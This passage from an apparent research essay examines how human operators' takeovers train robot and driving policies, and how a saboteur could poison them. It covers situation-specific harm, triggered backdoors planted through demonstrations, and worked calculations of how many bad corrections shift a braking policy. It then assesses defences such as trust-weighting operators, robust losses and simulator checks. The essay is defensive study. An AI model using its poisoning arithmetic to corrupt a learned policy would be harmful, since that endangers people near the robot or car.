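These figures assume that the policy fits the data for each situation exactly, but a neural network does not store a separate answer for every situation. Honest braking in similar scenes might pull the policy back toward the right action, or the bad corrections might also worsen its behavior in those scenes. We can't tell from arithmetic which effect is larger.

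### General, situational and triggered harm

Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, note that attackers may try to degrade a model's performance or implant a particular behavior. An ordinary situation or a cue chosen by the attacker can trigger an implanted behavior, and the difference matters for takeovers.

General degradation makes the policy worse at most of what it does. A car might steer more jerkily on every road, or a robot might drop all kinds of objects more often. A single operator who supplies a small share of the training data would struggle to cause this, because honest data covers ordinary situations thoroughly. If it did happen, it would probably show up in the success rates that engineers already measure.

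An operator can also tie the harm to one situation, as in the braking example. The policy behaves normally everywhere else, so its average scores barely change, and engineers would see the problem only if their tests included that situation. The operator doesn't need to do anything more, because the harm occurs whenever traffic or the task produces the situation. But the operator also can't choose who is harmed, and an honest test driver might be the first person to encounter the problem.

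A backdoor gives an attacker more control. The policy handles a situation well until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears, such as a particular object or word, and then does something else. To teach this, the data has to pair the bad action with the trigger and show good behavior when the trigger is absent. Honest operators would unknowingly supply the good behavior. A test would reveal the problem only if it included the trigger, which the engineers don't know.

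Researchers have planted backdoors through recorded demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) did so by replacing 5 of 500 demonstrations, or 1%. The robot carried out the replacements in a physics simulator, which makes them more like a takeover than an edited file would be. But they were complete demonstrations, and a takeover supplies only part of a run. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) warns that a single malicious contributor can poison a shared robot dataset. Neither shows that an operator could plant a backdoor through takeovers alone.

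### How far later data and retraining undo the harm

Honest corrections dilute dishonest ones. If other operators add 40 good corrections to the 20 in the rare situation, the bad ones make up 12 of 60. A policy that learns the average then brakes at 2.2 m/s² instead of 0.6, and a policy that samples from the data accelerates 20% of the time instead of 60%. A policy that learns the median needs only five good corrections beyond the original 20 to learn the right action, while one that learns the average needs 220 to come within 0.2 m/s² of it.

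Collecting 220 more honest corrections could take a very long time in a situation that has produced only eight so far. The policy's bad behavior might speed this up, because the next honest operator who sees the car accelerate when it should brake will take over and record a good correction. That correction comes too late to protect anyone in front of the car the first time it accelerates. This process also works less well against a backdoor, which honest operators may never trigger.

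If nobody steps in, the damage can compound. Once the policy has learned to accelerate in the rare situation, it produces new recordings of itself doing so, and Intervention Weighted Regression would train on those too.

Deleting old data would eventually remove a saboteur's recordings, but when Liu and colleagues limited the memory of Sirius, deleting the oldest runs first gave worse results than keeping everything. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers worked best. That rule makes sense when operators are honest, but if a saboteur took over constantly, it would keep their runs longest.

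Engineers can also retrain from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. In *π\*0.6*, each round of training on a task starts from the general-purpose model that predates any data from the robot's work on that task, rather than from the previous round's policy. Physical Intelligence found that this helped prevent drift, the accumulation of unwanted changes over several rounds. It also means that a bad round doesn't affect the parameters from which the next round starts.

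Each round in *π\*0.6* trains on all the data collected for the task so far, so a bad correction from the first round is used again in the second and third. Starting from a clean checkpoint removes its influence only if somebody also deletes the correction from the data. To delete everything a dishonest operator contributed, engineers need a record of who was at the controls during each takeover.

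## The case for weighting operators by trust or consistency

A record of who made each takeover would also let engineers limit a dishonest operator's influence with a low trust weight, even before anyone has proved sabotage.

Take the rare situation from earlier, in which twelve dishonest corrections (+1 m/s²) outnumbered eight honest ones (−3 m/s²) and the average was −0.6. Suppose the dishonest operator's record in other situations had already cut their trust weight to 0.1. The average would then be

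(8 × −3 + 12 × 0.1 × 1) / (8 + 12 × 0.1) = −2.5

and the policy would brake almost as hard as the honest operators did. A policy that samples from the data would accelerate 13% of the time instead of 60%. Comparing the twenty actions with each other could not achieve this, because the bad ones are in the majority. The evidence against the operator has to come from somewhere else, and a personal record can supply it.

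The weights are hard to set when nobody knows the right action in most situations. Statisticians faced the same problem long before robots learned from people.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, in which observers make mistakes and the true answer is often unavailable. Their model estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together. The documentation of Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, describes the procedure as two alternating steps:

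1. Using the current error rates, estimate how likely each possible answer is to be the true one.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate each person's error rates again.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose yes and no are equally common answers, and people make mistakes independently. One person who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two people who are right 60% of the time say no. The odds in favor of yes are (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 4 to 1, so yes is more likely to be correct even though most people said no.

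A person who is nearly always wrong is useful too. If somebody is right only 10% of the time, their "no" is as good as a reliable person's "yes". Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues built this into the model that they introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Each labeler has an ability α, which can be negative, and each image has a parameter β, which is larger for easier images. The probability of a correct label is

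p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

With β = 1, a labeler with ability 2 is right 88% of the time, one with ability 0 is guessing, and one with ability −2 is right 12% of the time. Whitehill and colleagues call a labeler with negative ability adversarial, whether the cause is malice or a consistent misunderstanding.

Whitehill and colleagues tested their model on 160 photographs of smiles. Twenty online workers judged whether each smile showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts provided the reference answers. The model's answers matched the experts' on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for a majority vote. They then added up to 750 labels from simulated adversaries to the 3,572 real ones. The majority vote's accuracy fell steeply, while the model identified the adversaries, reversed their labels and stayed accurate.

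This is encouraging evidence that the model can handle deliberate sabotage, but the adversaries supplied at most 17% of the labels. A larger share could be a problem because the model fits the data equally well if we reverse every true answer and change the sign of every ability. From the labels alone, it therefore can't tell whether the saboteurs are the minority or the majority. Whitehill and colleagues break the tie by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which implies that about 84% of labelers do better than chance. They can also fix the answers to images whose true label is known.

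Reversing a saboteur's labels works because there are only two possible answers. If we learn that an operator always steers the wrong way around an obstacle, we still don't know the right steering angle. Crowd workers can also all label the same image, but two robot operators may never reach the same situation, and their earlier actions affect which situations they reach. There may also be several good actions in one situation.

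### How ILEED estimates expertise

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to imitation learning with a method called ILEED. It requires each recording to be labeled with the person who produced it, but nobody has to grade the recordings or rank the people.

It describes each situation with a list of numbers, called a state embedding, showing how much the situation depends on each of several skills. Each demonstrator has a matching list, the demonstrator embedding, showing how good they are at each skill. Both lists are learned during training, and the skills have no names. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) had already let an annotator's reliability vary with the item.

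ILEED multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

ρ = σ(f(s) · ω)

Here f(s) is the state embedding, ω is the demonstrator embedding, and σ is the S-shaped function that Whitehill and colleagues also use. The result, ρ, is the person's expertise in that situation. Suppose the two skills happened to be parking and merging, and a driver's embedding is (1.5, −1). In a parking situation with the embedding (2, 0), the sum is 3 and the driver's expertise is 0.95. In a merging situation with the embedding (0, 2), the sum is −2 and their expertise is 0.12.

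The model then assumes that a person choosing from a fixed set of actions follows the best policy with probability ρ, their expertise, and otherwise picks an action at random. With four actions and an expertise of 0.8, a driver takes the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If actions are continuous, the person's actions are centered on the same values as the best policy's but spread out more as expertise falls.

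Because the best policy is unknown, ILEED fits the policy, the state embeddings and the demonstrator embeddings together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. People whose actions the shared policy predicts well receive high expertise, which gives their actions more influence on the policy. For continuous actions, this amounts to a trust weight. If one person's standard deviation is twice another's, each of that person's actions gets a quarter of the weight in fitting the policy's mean action. Setting everyone's expertise to 1 reduces ILEED to ordinary behavior cloning.

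Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, improving the final reward by 7% on average and by as much as 60%. The most dramatic result came from a simulated grid with moving obstacles, where one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. Behavior cloning scored 0.18 out of a possible 1, while ILEED scored 0.91. One good demonstrator was enough because the other nine had no common pattern to copy.

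The improvement was smaller with real people. Six operators of varying skill used a simulated arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their data, the average success rate was 66.4% with ILEED and 61.6% with a strong version of behavior cloning. When the training data included all six operators, both methods reached 78.0%. In a test on chess endgames, ILEED sorted five groups of players into the correct order of skill without seeing their ratings, although its scores for them ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

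ILEED's most relevant feature for takeovers is that it can model expertise that changes with the situation, because an operator may be reliable in one place and harmful in another. Beliaev and colleagues found that this feature did not help in any of those three experiments, so they gave each person a single score. It did help in a simulation with three tasks and three demonstrators, each an expert at a different task. When the demonstrators acted almost at random outside their own task, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When all three were competent at all three tasks, ILEED scored slightly below them, at 0.89 against 0.94.

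Another simulation suggests how much can be gained by knowing which teachers to trust. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained simulated robots on the judgments of four artificial teachers with different specialties, who compared pairs of recordings. Choosing the best teacher for each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the average reward on a walking task from 259 to 890. But the software had direct access to the teachers' true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out is impossible with real people.

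### A demonstrator who is consistently wrong on purpose

The lowest expertise score ILEED can assign is zero, which means random behavior, so the method cannot represent a person who reliably picks a bad action. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and suggest that future versions could include errors other than noise.

For example, four operators reach the same situation and can brake, accelerate, turn left or turn right. Three brake and one, a saboteur, deliberately accelerates. If braking is best, the model assigns the three honest operators an expertise of 1 and the saboteur an expertise of 0, which means acting at random. A random action has a 1/4 chance of being "accelerate", so the probability of the observed actions is 1/4. If accelerating is best, the other three must all have braked at random, which has a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64.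 The observed actions are 16 times as probable if braking is best, so the policy learns to brake and gives the saboteur's action no weight.

So ILEED can defend against deliberate bad behavior even though it wrongly models that behavior as noise. But if three of the four operators accelerated, the same calculation would favor accelerating by 16 to 1. ILEED would then give the honest operator an expertise of 0 and train the policy on the saboteurs' data.

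With continuous actions, a saboteur in the minority also loses influence quickly if the bell curve stays centered on the honest drivers. Suppose honest drivers stay within about 1 degree of the right steering angle and the saboteur is always 10 degrees off. The model then has to give the saboteur a standard deviation of about 10 degrees, so each of the saboteur's actions counts about a hundredth as much as an honest driver's. But ILEED represents continuous policies as a mixture of several bell curves so that it can learn more than one good way to act, and it might learn the saboteur's angle as one of them. Beliaev and colleagues tested noisy and less skilled demonstrators, so their experiments do not show which outcome a saboteur would produce.

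In the example with twenty corrections, if ILEED estimated expertise mainly from that one situation, the twelve identical bad corrections would look more expert than the eight honest ones, which varied slightly. With a long record across many situations, the honest operators would probably keep their influence, provided that the saboteur had also behaved badly elsewhere. But a saboteur who understood the scoring would take care to behave well in other situations.

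### Weighting demonstrations instead of people

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues (2021) addresses structured bad behavior directly. It weights each demonstration rather than each person, so it works even if the log does not record who was in control. Hussein and colleagues call a demonstration adversarial if it does not follow any policy that a task expert would accept, a definition that covers tired or confused people as well as saboteurs.

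The method measures conflict between demonstrations by their effect on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are. It solves

min over w, max over π, of the entropy of π

where w is the list of weights and π is the policy. For any given weights, the inner step considers the policies that match the weighted demonstrations on a chosen set of features, and picks the least predictable one. This prevents the policy from being more certain than the data justifies. The outer step then chooses the weights that leave the least unpredictability, which means keeping demonstrations that agree with each other. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and all the weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the engineers believe they can trust.

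The method depends on choosing M, the total weight, well. Suppose that at a single decision, four good demonstrations go left around an obstacle and two bad ones go right. With M = 4, keeping the four that go left makes the policy fully predictable, so the two bad ones get zero weight. With M = 5, the bad demonstrations must get at least one unit of weight, because no weight can exceed 1. With M = 2, keeping the two bad ones is as predictable as keeping two good ones, so the method has no basis for preferring either pair. The engineers therefore need to know roughly how many demonstrations are bad before they start.

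Hussein and colleagues tested the method on two simple control problems with six demonstrations each. They made adversarial demonstrations by swapping the expert's two possible actions at every step. With two adversarial demonstrations and four correct ones, the method gave the adversarial ones a weight of zero and its performance held steady, while the other methods got worse. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method produced an essentially random policy. By contrast, the method could detect demonstrations made of random actions even when they outnumbered the correct ones.

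In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, the test closest to ordinary robot work was making tea. Hussein and colleagues recorded three people making tea 12 times each, in whatever order they preferred, then added demonstrations that left out an ingredient. Behavior cloning became less accurate with each addition, but the weighted method stayed accurate until the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones. This is evidence that the method can tolerate honest differences in style, since it did not treat people who added the milk and sugar in different orders as saboteurs.

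Two features of the method limit how far the results apply to takeovers. It handles only a fixed set of actions, such as "add milk", and Hussein and colleagues leave continuous control for future work. It also compares complete demonstrations, whereas a correction lasts a few seconds and may have few others to compare with. In the rare braking situation, the twelve bad corrections agree perfectly, so a method that rewards agreement would keep them and discard the eight honest ones. Without operator names, it also could not use the operator's record from elsewhere.

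### Separating good behavior from bad without labels

A more recent method, LEOS-IL, combines a score for each demonstrator with a more realistic model of bad behavior. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that people's errors usually have a pattern. They assume that every demonstrator's data mixes actions from one good policy and one bad policy, and that only the proportions differ from person to person. The bad policy can be anything, including deliberate sabotage, but it has to be the same for everyone.

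The method first trains software to guess which person produced each action. Suppose 90% of Ann's actions and 10% of Ben's are good, and they supply equal amounts of data. Ann then produced 90% of the good actions and 10% of the bad ones, so the guesses separate the actions into two groups. The method estimates each person's share of good actions from these groups, uses the estimates to sort the actions again, and repeats. If everyone had the same share, the guesses would not help separate good actions from bad. When the estimates are nearly equal, the method treats this as a failure and restarts from different random values.

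Sorting the actions into groups does not reveal which group is good. The scores can come out reversed, with the worst demonstrator rated the best. Whitehill and colleagues' model has the same symmetry. Pan and colleagues solve this by having an expert check five actions. If most of those five labels are wrong, the software reverses every label. Checking a single action worked about as well in their tests.

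In the second stage, a simulated robot practices the task and receives more reward for actions that look good according to the first stage. The software keeps revising its sorting as the robot improves. Pan and colleagues call this stage "online", although it takes place in simulation, after the expert's checks.

The tests of LEOS-IL used simulated robots that walk, run or swim. Six demonstrators contributed 5,000 samples each, drawn from a fully trained policy and a half-trained one. When the demonstrators' shares of good actions ranged from 10 to 90%, the first stage sorted more than 99.9% of the samples correctly. On a four-legged robot, LEOS-IL earned an average reward of 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for behavior cloning. Some of that gap must come from LEOS-IL's practice in simulation, which the other two methods lacked. But ILEED only slightly outperformed behavior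 cloning, which fits the argument that a model of random errors copes poorly with errors that follow a pattern.

The estimates were much worse when all the demonstrators were poor and similar, with shares of good actions between 5 and 15%. Pan and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrators for the four-legged robot:

| Number of demonstrators | Average error, shares from 10 to 90% | Average error, shares from 5 to 15% | Final reward, shares from 5 to 15% |
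|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 points | 2.3 points | 6,147 |
| 6 | 0.03 points | 9.7 points | 5,932 |
| 4 | 0.05 points | 5.8 points | 5,637 |
| 2 | 0.10 points | 14.0 points | 6,051 |

With two poor demonstrators, whose true shares were 5% and 15%, the method estimated 19% and 29%. It ranked them correctly but overrated both by 14 percentage points. Errors generally grew as the number of demonstrators fell, though four did better than six in the harder test. Fewer demonstrators also meant less data in total, so the test does not separate the two causes. The final reward barely fell, because practice in simulation corrected many early mistakes.

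Like Hussein and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL depends on a good estimate of how much of the data is sound. In the harder test, 10% of the samples were good. When Pan and colleagues set the method to treat the best-scoring 20% as good instead of 10%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. The method was just as sensitive to the assumed share of good behavior in the setting where it will be used. Raising this assumed share from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the accuracy of the first stage from 90% to 20%.

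### Three meanings of consistency

People who propose weighting operators by consistency may mean any of three measurements. The first is agreement with other people, which largely determines the scores in ILEED and in Dawid and Skene's model. The second is agreement with oneself, or doing much the same thing each time a situation recurs. Spencer and colleagues asked for this when they told their driver to intervene as consistently as possible. The third is agreement with known-good answers, such as the image labels that Whitehill and colleagues can hold fixed or the actions that Pan and colleagues have an expert check.

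The three can rank the same people differently:

| Operator | Agrees with others | Agrees with own past actions | Agrees with known-good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and conventional | High | High | High |
| Skilled, with an unusual method | Low | High | High, if the answers allow for the method |
| Well-meaning but clumsy | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Repeats the same harmful action | Low, unless others do it too | High | Low |

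An operator's consistency with their own past actions is a poor basis for trust when they may be acting in bad faith. A saboteur who accelerates toward every stopped car is more consistent than an honest operator who brakes a little differently each time. An employer might still reasonably use consistency to help find operators who are tired or badly trained.

Weighting operators by their agreement with others identifies a lone saboteur, but it also penalizes anyone who knows something the rest do not. If most drivers brake late for a badly marked crossing and one local driver brakes early, the local driver is the outlier. Only known-good answers can show that the majority is wrong. They also take the most work to obtain, because somebody has to decide what the right action was, and takeovers often happen in situations where that is unclear.

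### What a trust-weighting scheme requires

Any scheme of this kind needs three things:

- A stable identity for each operator, so that evidence from one takeover can affect the weight of another.
- Overlapping situations, in which several people act or in which one person's action can be compared with a verified one.
- A reliable majority, or some verified data to take its place.

An employer can meet the first requirement by having operators log in and storing the operator's name with each takeover. Each operator also needs a long enough record. If reviewers approve 18 of an operator's 20 checked takeovers, the operator's true approval rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97%, too wide a range to distinguish a careful operator from a careless one.

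Overlap is harder to arrange for takeovers than for ordinary demonstrations because each person decides when to take over, and only one operator may have corrected a given rare situation. ILEED's theory assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of reaching every situation. Beliaev and colleagues also show that without enough connection between situations, the model can misidentify one policy as a noisier version of another. Pan and colleagues' method does not require every person to cover every situation, but it assumes that they all share the same good and bad policies. An employer could create overlap by rotating operators between sites or by having them all respond to the same recorded scenes in a simulator. The simulator would also provide known-good answers if experts had agreed on the right response to each scene.

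The third requirement applies to each rare situation as well as to the whole fleet. Giving each operator a single score across all situations helps in the rare ones, because the score includes evidence from situations where most operators are honest. Scores that are more specific to a situation use less of that evidence.

Drivers of privately owned cars are the hardest case, because the first requirement depends on the carmaker's privacy terms. If the terms let the company keep an account or vehicle number with each clip, it can build up a record. A random code would work as well without revealing a name, if it stayed the same across clips. If the company removes every identifier before storing the clips, or changes the code frequently, it has no history to calculate a weight from. The reason a driver selects on a Tesla's screen after a takeover can't replace that history, because it describes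 only one event and a dishonest driver can choose any answer.

Even a permanent vehicle code identifies a car, not a driver. If one member of a household makes 90 good takeovers and another makes 10 bad ones, the car's record is 90% good, so the bad takeovers receive nearly full weight and the good ones lose a little. A company could reduce this problem by linking clips to driver profiles or phone keys, but it would have to collect more personal information about every customer to guard against a few bad drivers.

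## The case for judging each correction by its consequences

Judging the correction instead of the driver removes the need to know which member of a household was driving. On this view, an action isn't correct merely because a person took it, and it should influence the policy only to the extent that it improves the task's expected outcome. A bad swerve would then lose its influence even if a loyal employee made it, and the policy could still learn from a saboteur's occasional good one.

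Judging corrections by their consequences is most attractive in the rare situation with twelve bad corrections and eight honest ones. Comparing the corrections with each other favors accelerating, but accelerating toward a stopped car ends in a collision no matter how many recordings show it. It is hard to find a measure of consequences that a dishonest operator can't influence. Several methods that don't assume expert labels still get their measure from the person who took over.

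### Penalizing what came before the takeover

RLIF, which penalizes the last step before a takeover, relies on people being better at spotting mistakes than at fixing them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment. RLIF instead lowers the value of whatever led to the emergency, so the policy learns to avoid such emergencies.

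With RLIF, a supervisor who drives poorly can still train a good policy by judging well when to step in. Luo and colleagues prove that the RLIF policy falls short of the best possible policy by no more than an error term plus the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the supervisor's own control and that of the policy the supervisor uses as a standard when deciding whether to step in. Of these two shortfalls, the matching bound for DAgger includes only the first.

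Luo and colleagues tested this with programmed supervisors that had separate skills for acting and judging. A supervisor took over with a probability of about 95% when a reference value function rated the supervisor's action clearly above the robot's, and about 5% otherwise. One task was a simulated two-legged walker, where a score of 100 matches a reference expert. With a supervisor whose own walking scored about 20, RLIF trained a policy that scored 103, while HG-DAgger, which copied the supervisor, scored 12. On a real arm supervised by a human, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and then succeeded in every test trial.

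The results were much worse when the supervisor judged badly. These scores are for the same walker and the same poor supervisor:

| How the supervisor chose when to take over | Final score of the RLIF policy |
|---|---|
| With an accurate value function | 102.9 |
| With a value function trained on a mediocre policy's data | 66.8 |
| With a value function trained on a very poor policy's data | 33.6 |
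| At random | 19.1 |

A saboteur can time takeovers to give false information about the quality of the robot's actions, whereas random timing gives none. In Luo and colleagues' proof, the supervisor takes over with probability β when the robot's action is bad enough to deserve it, and with probability 1 − β when it isn't. The proof requires β to be greater than 0.5. A saboteur who left bad actions alone and interrupted good ones would have a β close to zero.

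Suppose honest supervisors have a β of 0.95, a saboteur has a β of 0.05, and the saboteur supervises 60% of the robot's encounters with a rare situation. In that situation, bad actions lead to a takeover 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 41% of the time, and good actions 59% of the time. A policy that learns to avoid takeovers would therefore choose the bad actions. If the saboteur supervised fewer than half of the encounters, the signal would be weaker but still favor good behavior.

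RLIF also doesn't penalize the saboteur's own driving. It trains on the person's actions as well as the robot's, and since nobody takes over from the person, those steps receive a reward of 0, the highest available. A collision during a bad takeover therefore brings no penalty unless the engineers add a separate reward for the task.

### Modeling why the person took over

MILE replaces the fixed penalty with a model of the decision to step in. If a robot's arm moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter, a person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how much better they could do themselves. In *MILE*, the probability of a takeover is

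P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of taking over and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If c is 1, a person whose action is better by 2 takes over 84% of the time, and a person who could do no better than the robot takes over 16% of the time. The robot's expected action comes from the person's mental model of it, because people have to decide before they see what the robot does next.

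MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the mental model. Half of the loss measures how well they predict whether the person took over, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the person's actions during takeovers. On a real robot arm pushing an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three runs each, while three methods that copy corrections made little progress. In a study with ten people, it also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural-network classifier.

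However, MILE never measures the value of an action. It assumes that people are noisy experts who choose better actions more often, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. It then substitutes the policy's own probabilities, which training fits to the person's behavior. MILE therefore assigns high value to whatever people choose often, without using any information about whether the task succeeds.

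A deliberately bad takeover would corrupt both parts of the loss. One part would count it as evidence that the robot's planned action was worse than the saboteur's, and the other would train the policy to copy what the saboteur did.

### A fading bonus and two critics

Q-OIL rewards the robot when it succeeds at the task and adds a small bonus for each step of a correction, which encourages the policy to explore in the direction the person suggested. The method was a response to evidence that honest corrections are often poor.

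It learns two critics, which are value functions that score an action in a given situation. The task critic uses only the task reward, and the optimistic critic adds the bonus. In *Q-OIL*, training moves each critic's score for a recorded action toward a target:

target for the task critic = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

target for the optimistic critic = r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The discount γ is 0.99, so a success one step later is worth 1% less. The bonus in the simulations was 0.025 for a step under human control and zero otherwise. The policy then learns to maximize

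average of Q_opt(s, a) over all recorded situations + 0.1 × average of log π(a_human | s) over the corrections

where Q_opt is the optimistic critic's score, a is an action chosen by the policy, and π(a_human | s) is the probability that the policy would do what the person did. The second part is an imitation term.

Both targets use the task critic's score for the next situation, which keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. If that score is 0.60 during a takeover, the task target is 0.594 and the optimistic target is 0.619. With a single critic, the target for the step before the takeover could be 0.99 × 0.619 = 0.613 instead of 0.588, so the mistake that prompted the takeover would receive nearly the whole bonus. In simulation, the success rate with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew.

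The bonus is meant to fade without a schedule. As the policy improves, people take over less often, so bonus steps make up a smaller share of the data and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic.

On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The clearest comparison used two-armed robots and a version of the method without the bonus:

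| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Time under human control, without the bonus and with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket (30 trials) | 0% | 50% | 25.2% and 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker (10 trials) | 30% | 70% | 23.8% and 10.7% |

Ten trials are too few to measure the size of the improvement on the pouring task. A separate simulation varied the skill of the programmed supervisor. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors, which completed the tasks 42 to 58% of the time. Those supervisors were still meant to complete the tasks, so the result is evidence about unskilled corrections but doesn't test sabotage.

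If the task critic is accurate, the bonus gives a saboteur little power. Near the end of a task, each wasted step loses about 0.01, so a bonus of 0.025 can offset two wasted steps but not a crash. The bonus may fade more slowly than intended, though. If only the saboteur has performed an action in a particular situation, every example of that action there carries the bonus, however rare takeovers have become elsewhere. The bonus would weaken only once the policy tried the action on its own.

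The imitation term is a bigger weakness because its weight stays at 0.1 and it copies every correction, whatever the critics' scores. Take the rare situation again, and suppose that both critics correctly score braking 0.5 above accelerating. If p is the policy's probability of accelerating and the situation is equally common in both parts of the objective, training maximizes

−0.5 · p + 0.1 · (0.6 · log p + 0.4 · log(1 − p))

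The best p is about 11%, far below the 60% that plain behavior cloning would produce. But people take over where the policy struggles, so rare situations are usually overrepresented among corrections. If such a situation were ten times as common there as in the full dataset, the 0.1 would effectively become 1, and the policy would accelerate about 48% of the time. Q-OIL's real policies choose continuous movements, so these figures only illustrate how a term that copies can outweigh an accurate critic.

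The critic can also accurately predict a success label that misses important differences in behavior. In the pouring task, a trial counted as a success if at least half the beans reached the beaker, so a habit of spilling a third of them would not have lowered the success rate. In driving, a car traveling at 10 m/s toward a stopped car 25 meters ahead could brake at 3 m/s² and stop with about 8 meters to spare. If an operator waited a second and a half and then braked at 5.3 m/s², the car would stop with half a meter to spare. If the only label is whether the cars collided, both count as successes, and the policy could learn to leave half a meter.

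### A loss that tolerates corrupted data

Many driving logs contain no useful label for success. An engineer can still limit the effect of a small amount of bad data on the policy by changing how training combines errors. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, do this with the median of means, an old statistical method. Suppose eight of nine measurements are 3 and the other is 300. Their mean is 36. If we split them at random into three batches of three, the batch means are 3, 3 and 102, and the median of those is 3.

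The method for imitation learning trains a policy alongside a rival policy:

1. Split the data at random into batches of equal size.
2. For each batch, calculate how much worse the policy predicts the recorded actions than the rival does.
3. Find the batch where this difference is the median.
4. Using only that batch, adjust the policy to reduce the difference and the rival to increase it.

These steps repeat with a new random split each time. The policy does well only if no rival can predict the actions in a typical batch much better than it does.

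Let ε be the fraction of samples that an adversary has changed. Each batch may contain at most 1/(3ε) samples, so that most batches are clean. With 60,000 samples and ε = 10%, there are 20,000 batches of three samples each. The 6,000 changed samples can affect at most 6,000 batches, or 30%. Liu, Tang and colleagues state their guarantee for any ε below one half, but a batch must contain at least one sample, so the limit on batch size can't be met when ε exceeds one third.

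The guarantee allows the adversary to choose which samples to change and to replace them with anything. With high probability,

average of D² ≤ C · (log(|Π| / δ) / N + τ)

D is the distance between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's in one situation. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. C is a constant, N is the number of samples, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. The term τ is the final value of the training objective. Part of τ is proportional to the corrupted fraction ε, so collecting more data does not remove all of the error if ε stays the same.

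The average is over the situations that the expert encounters. If one situation makes up 0.1% of them, a policy that does the opposite of the expert there adds only 0.001 to the average. The twelve bad corrections from earlier were 0.06% of the data, well within the tolerated fraction. The guarantee therefore holds under this attack even if the policy accelerates toward the stopped car every time.

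A second guarantee, on total reward, is even looser. It bounds the loss by the square root of the right-hand side times 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 and a constant of 1, the bound allows a loss of 1,000, although the largest possible total reward is 100.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. On four simulated robots, Liu, Tang and colleagues replaced the actions in up to 20% of the samples with extreme or random values. Ordinary behavior cloning did much worse on this data, while their method nearly matched behavior cloning on clean data. Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's level. But they chose the corrupted samples at random, so good examples of similar situations outnumbered the bad ones, whereas a saboteur would concentrate the bad corrections in one place.

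The median might also discard honest corrections. If eight drivers respond correctly to something the policy has never handled, the batches containing their actions will probably have unusually large differences, so training will rarely select them. Yu and colleagues gave a similar warning about their loss filter.

### Checking corrections before training

Supporters of judging by consequences can reply that these weaknesses come from letting every correction into the training data, and that engineers could check each one first. A value function would compare the person's action with the one the policy was about to take. A simulator could go further and play out both actions from the moment of the takeover. In the example with the stopped car 25 meters ahead, the simulator would show the accelerating car hitting it after 2.2 seconds at about 12 m/s, and the engineers would reject the correction.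 Each of the twelve bad takeovers would fail this check on its own, so it wouldn't matter that they were the majority.

Most of the parts needed to judge corrections by their consequences already exist. Amin and colleagues train a value function on the outcomes of whole attempts, although their method, RECAP, does not use it to judge corrections. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses the right kind of filter. It selects examples with higher returns for the policy to copy and gives more weight to actions with a larger estimated advantage, but those examples were not human takeovers.

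Several recent methods instead adjust the learning software to fit the person's corrections. PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), assumes that the human's action should score higher than the policy's. If a critic scores the policy's action at 0.8 and the human's at 0.5, PACT treats the 0.3 difference as the critic's error and uses it to lower the value of the policy's actions before the takeover. This is useful if the critic is wrong, but if the person is a saboteur, PACT would penalize good behavior because the critic had correctly scored it above the saboteur's action.

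*BEE* (2026) requires the policy to follow corrections closely when they are consistent and gives it more room to improve the task's outcome when they vary. Twelve identical bad corrections would presumably restrict the policy more than eight honest ones that varied slightly.

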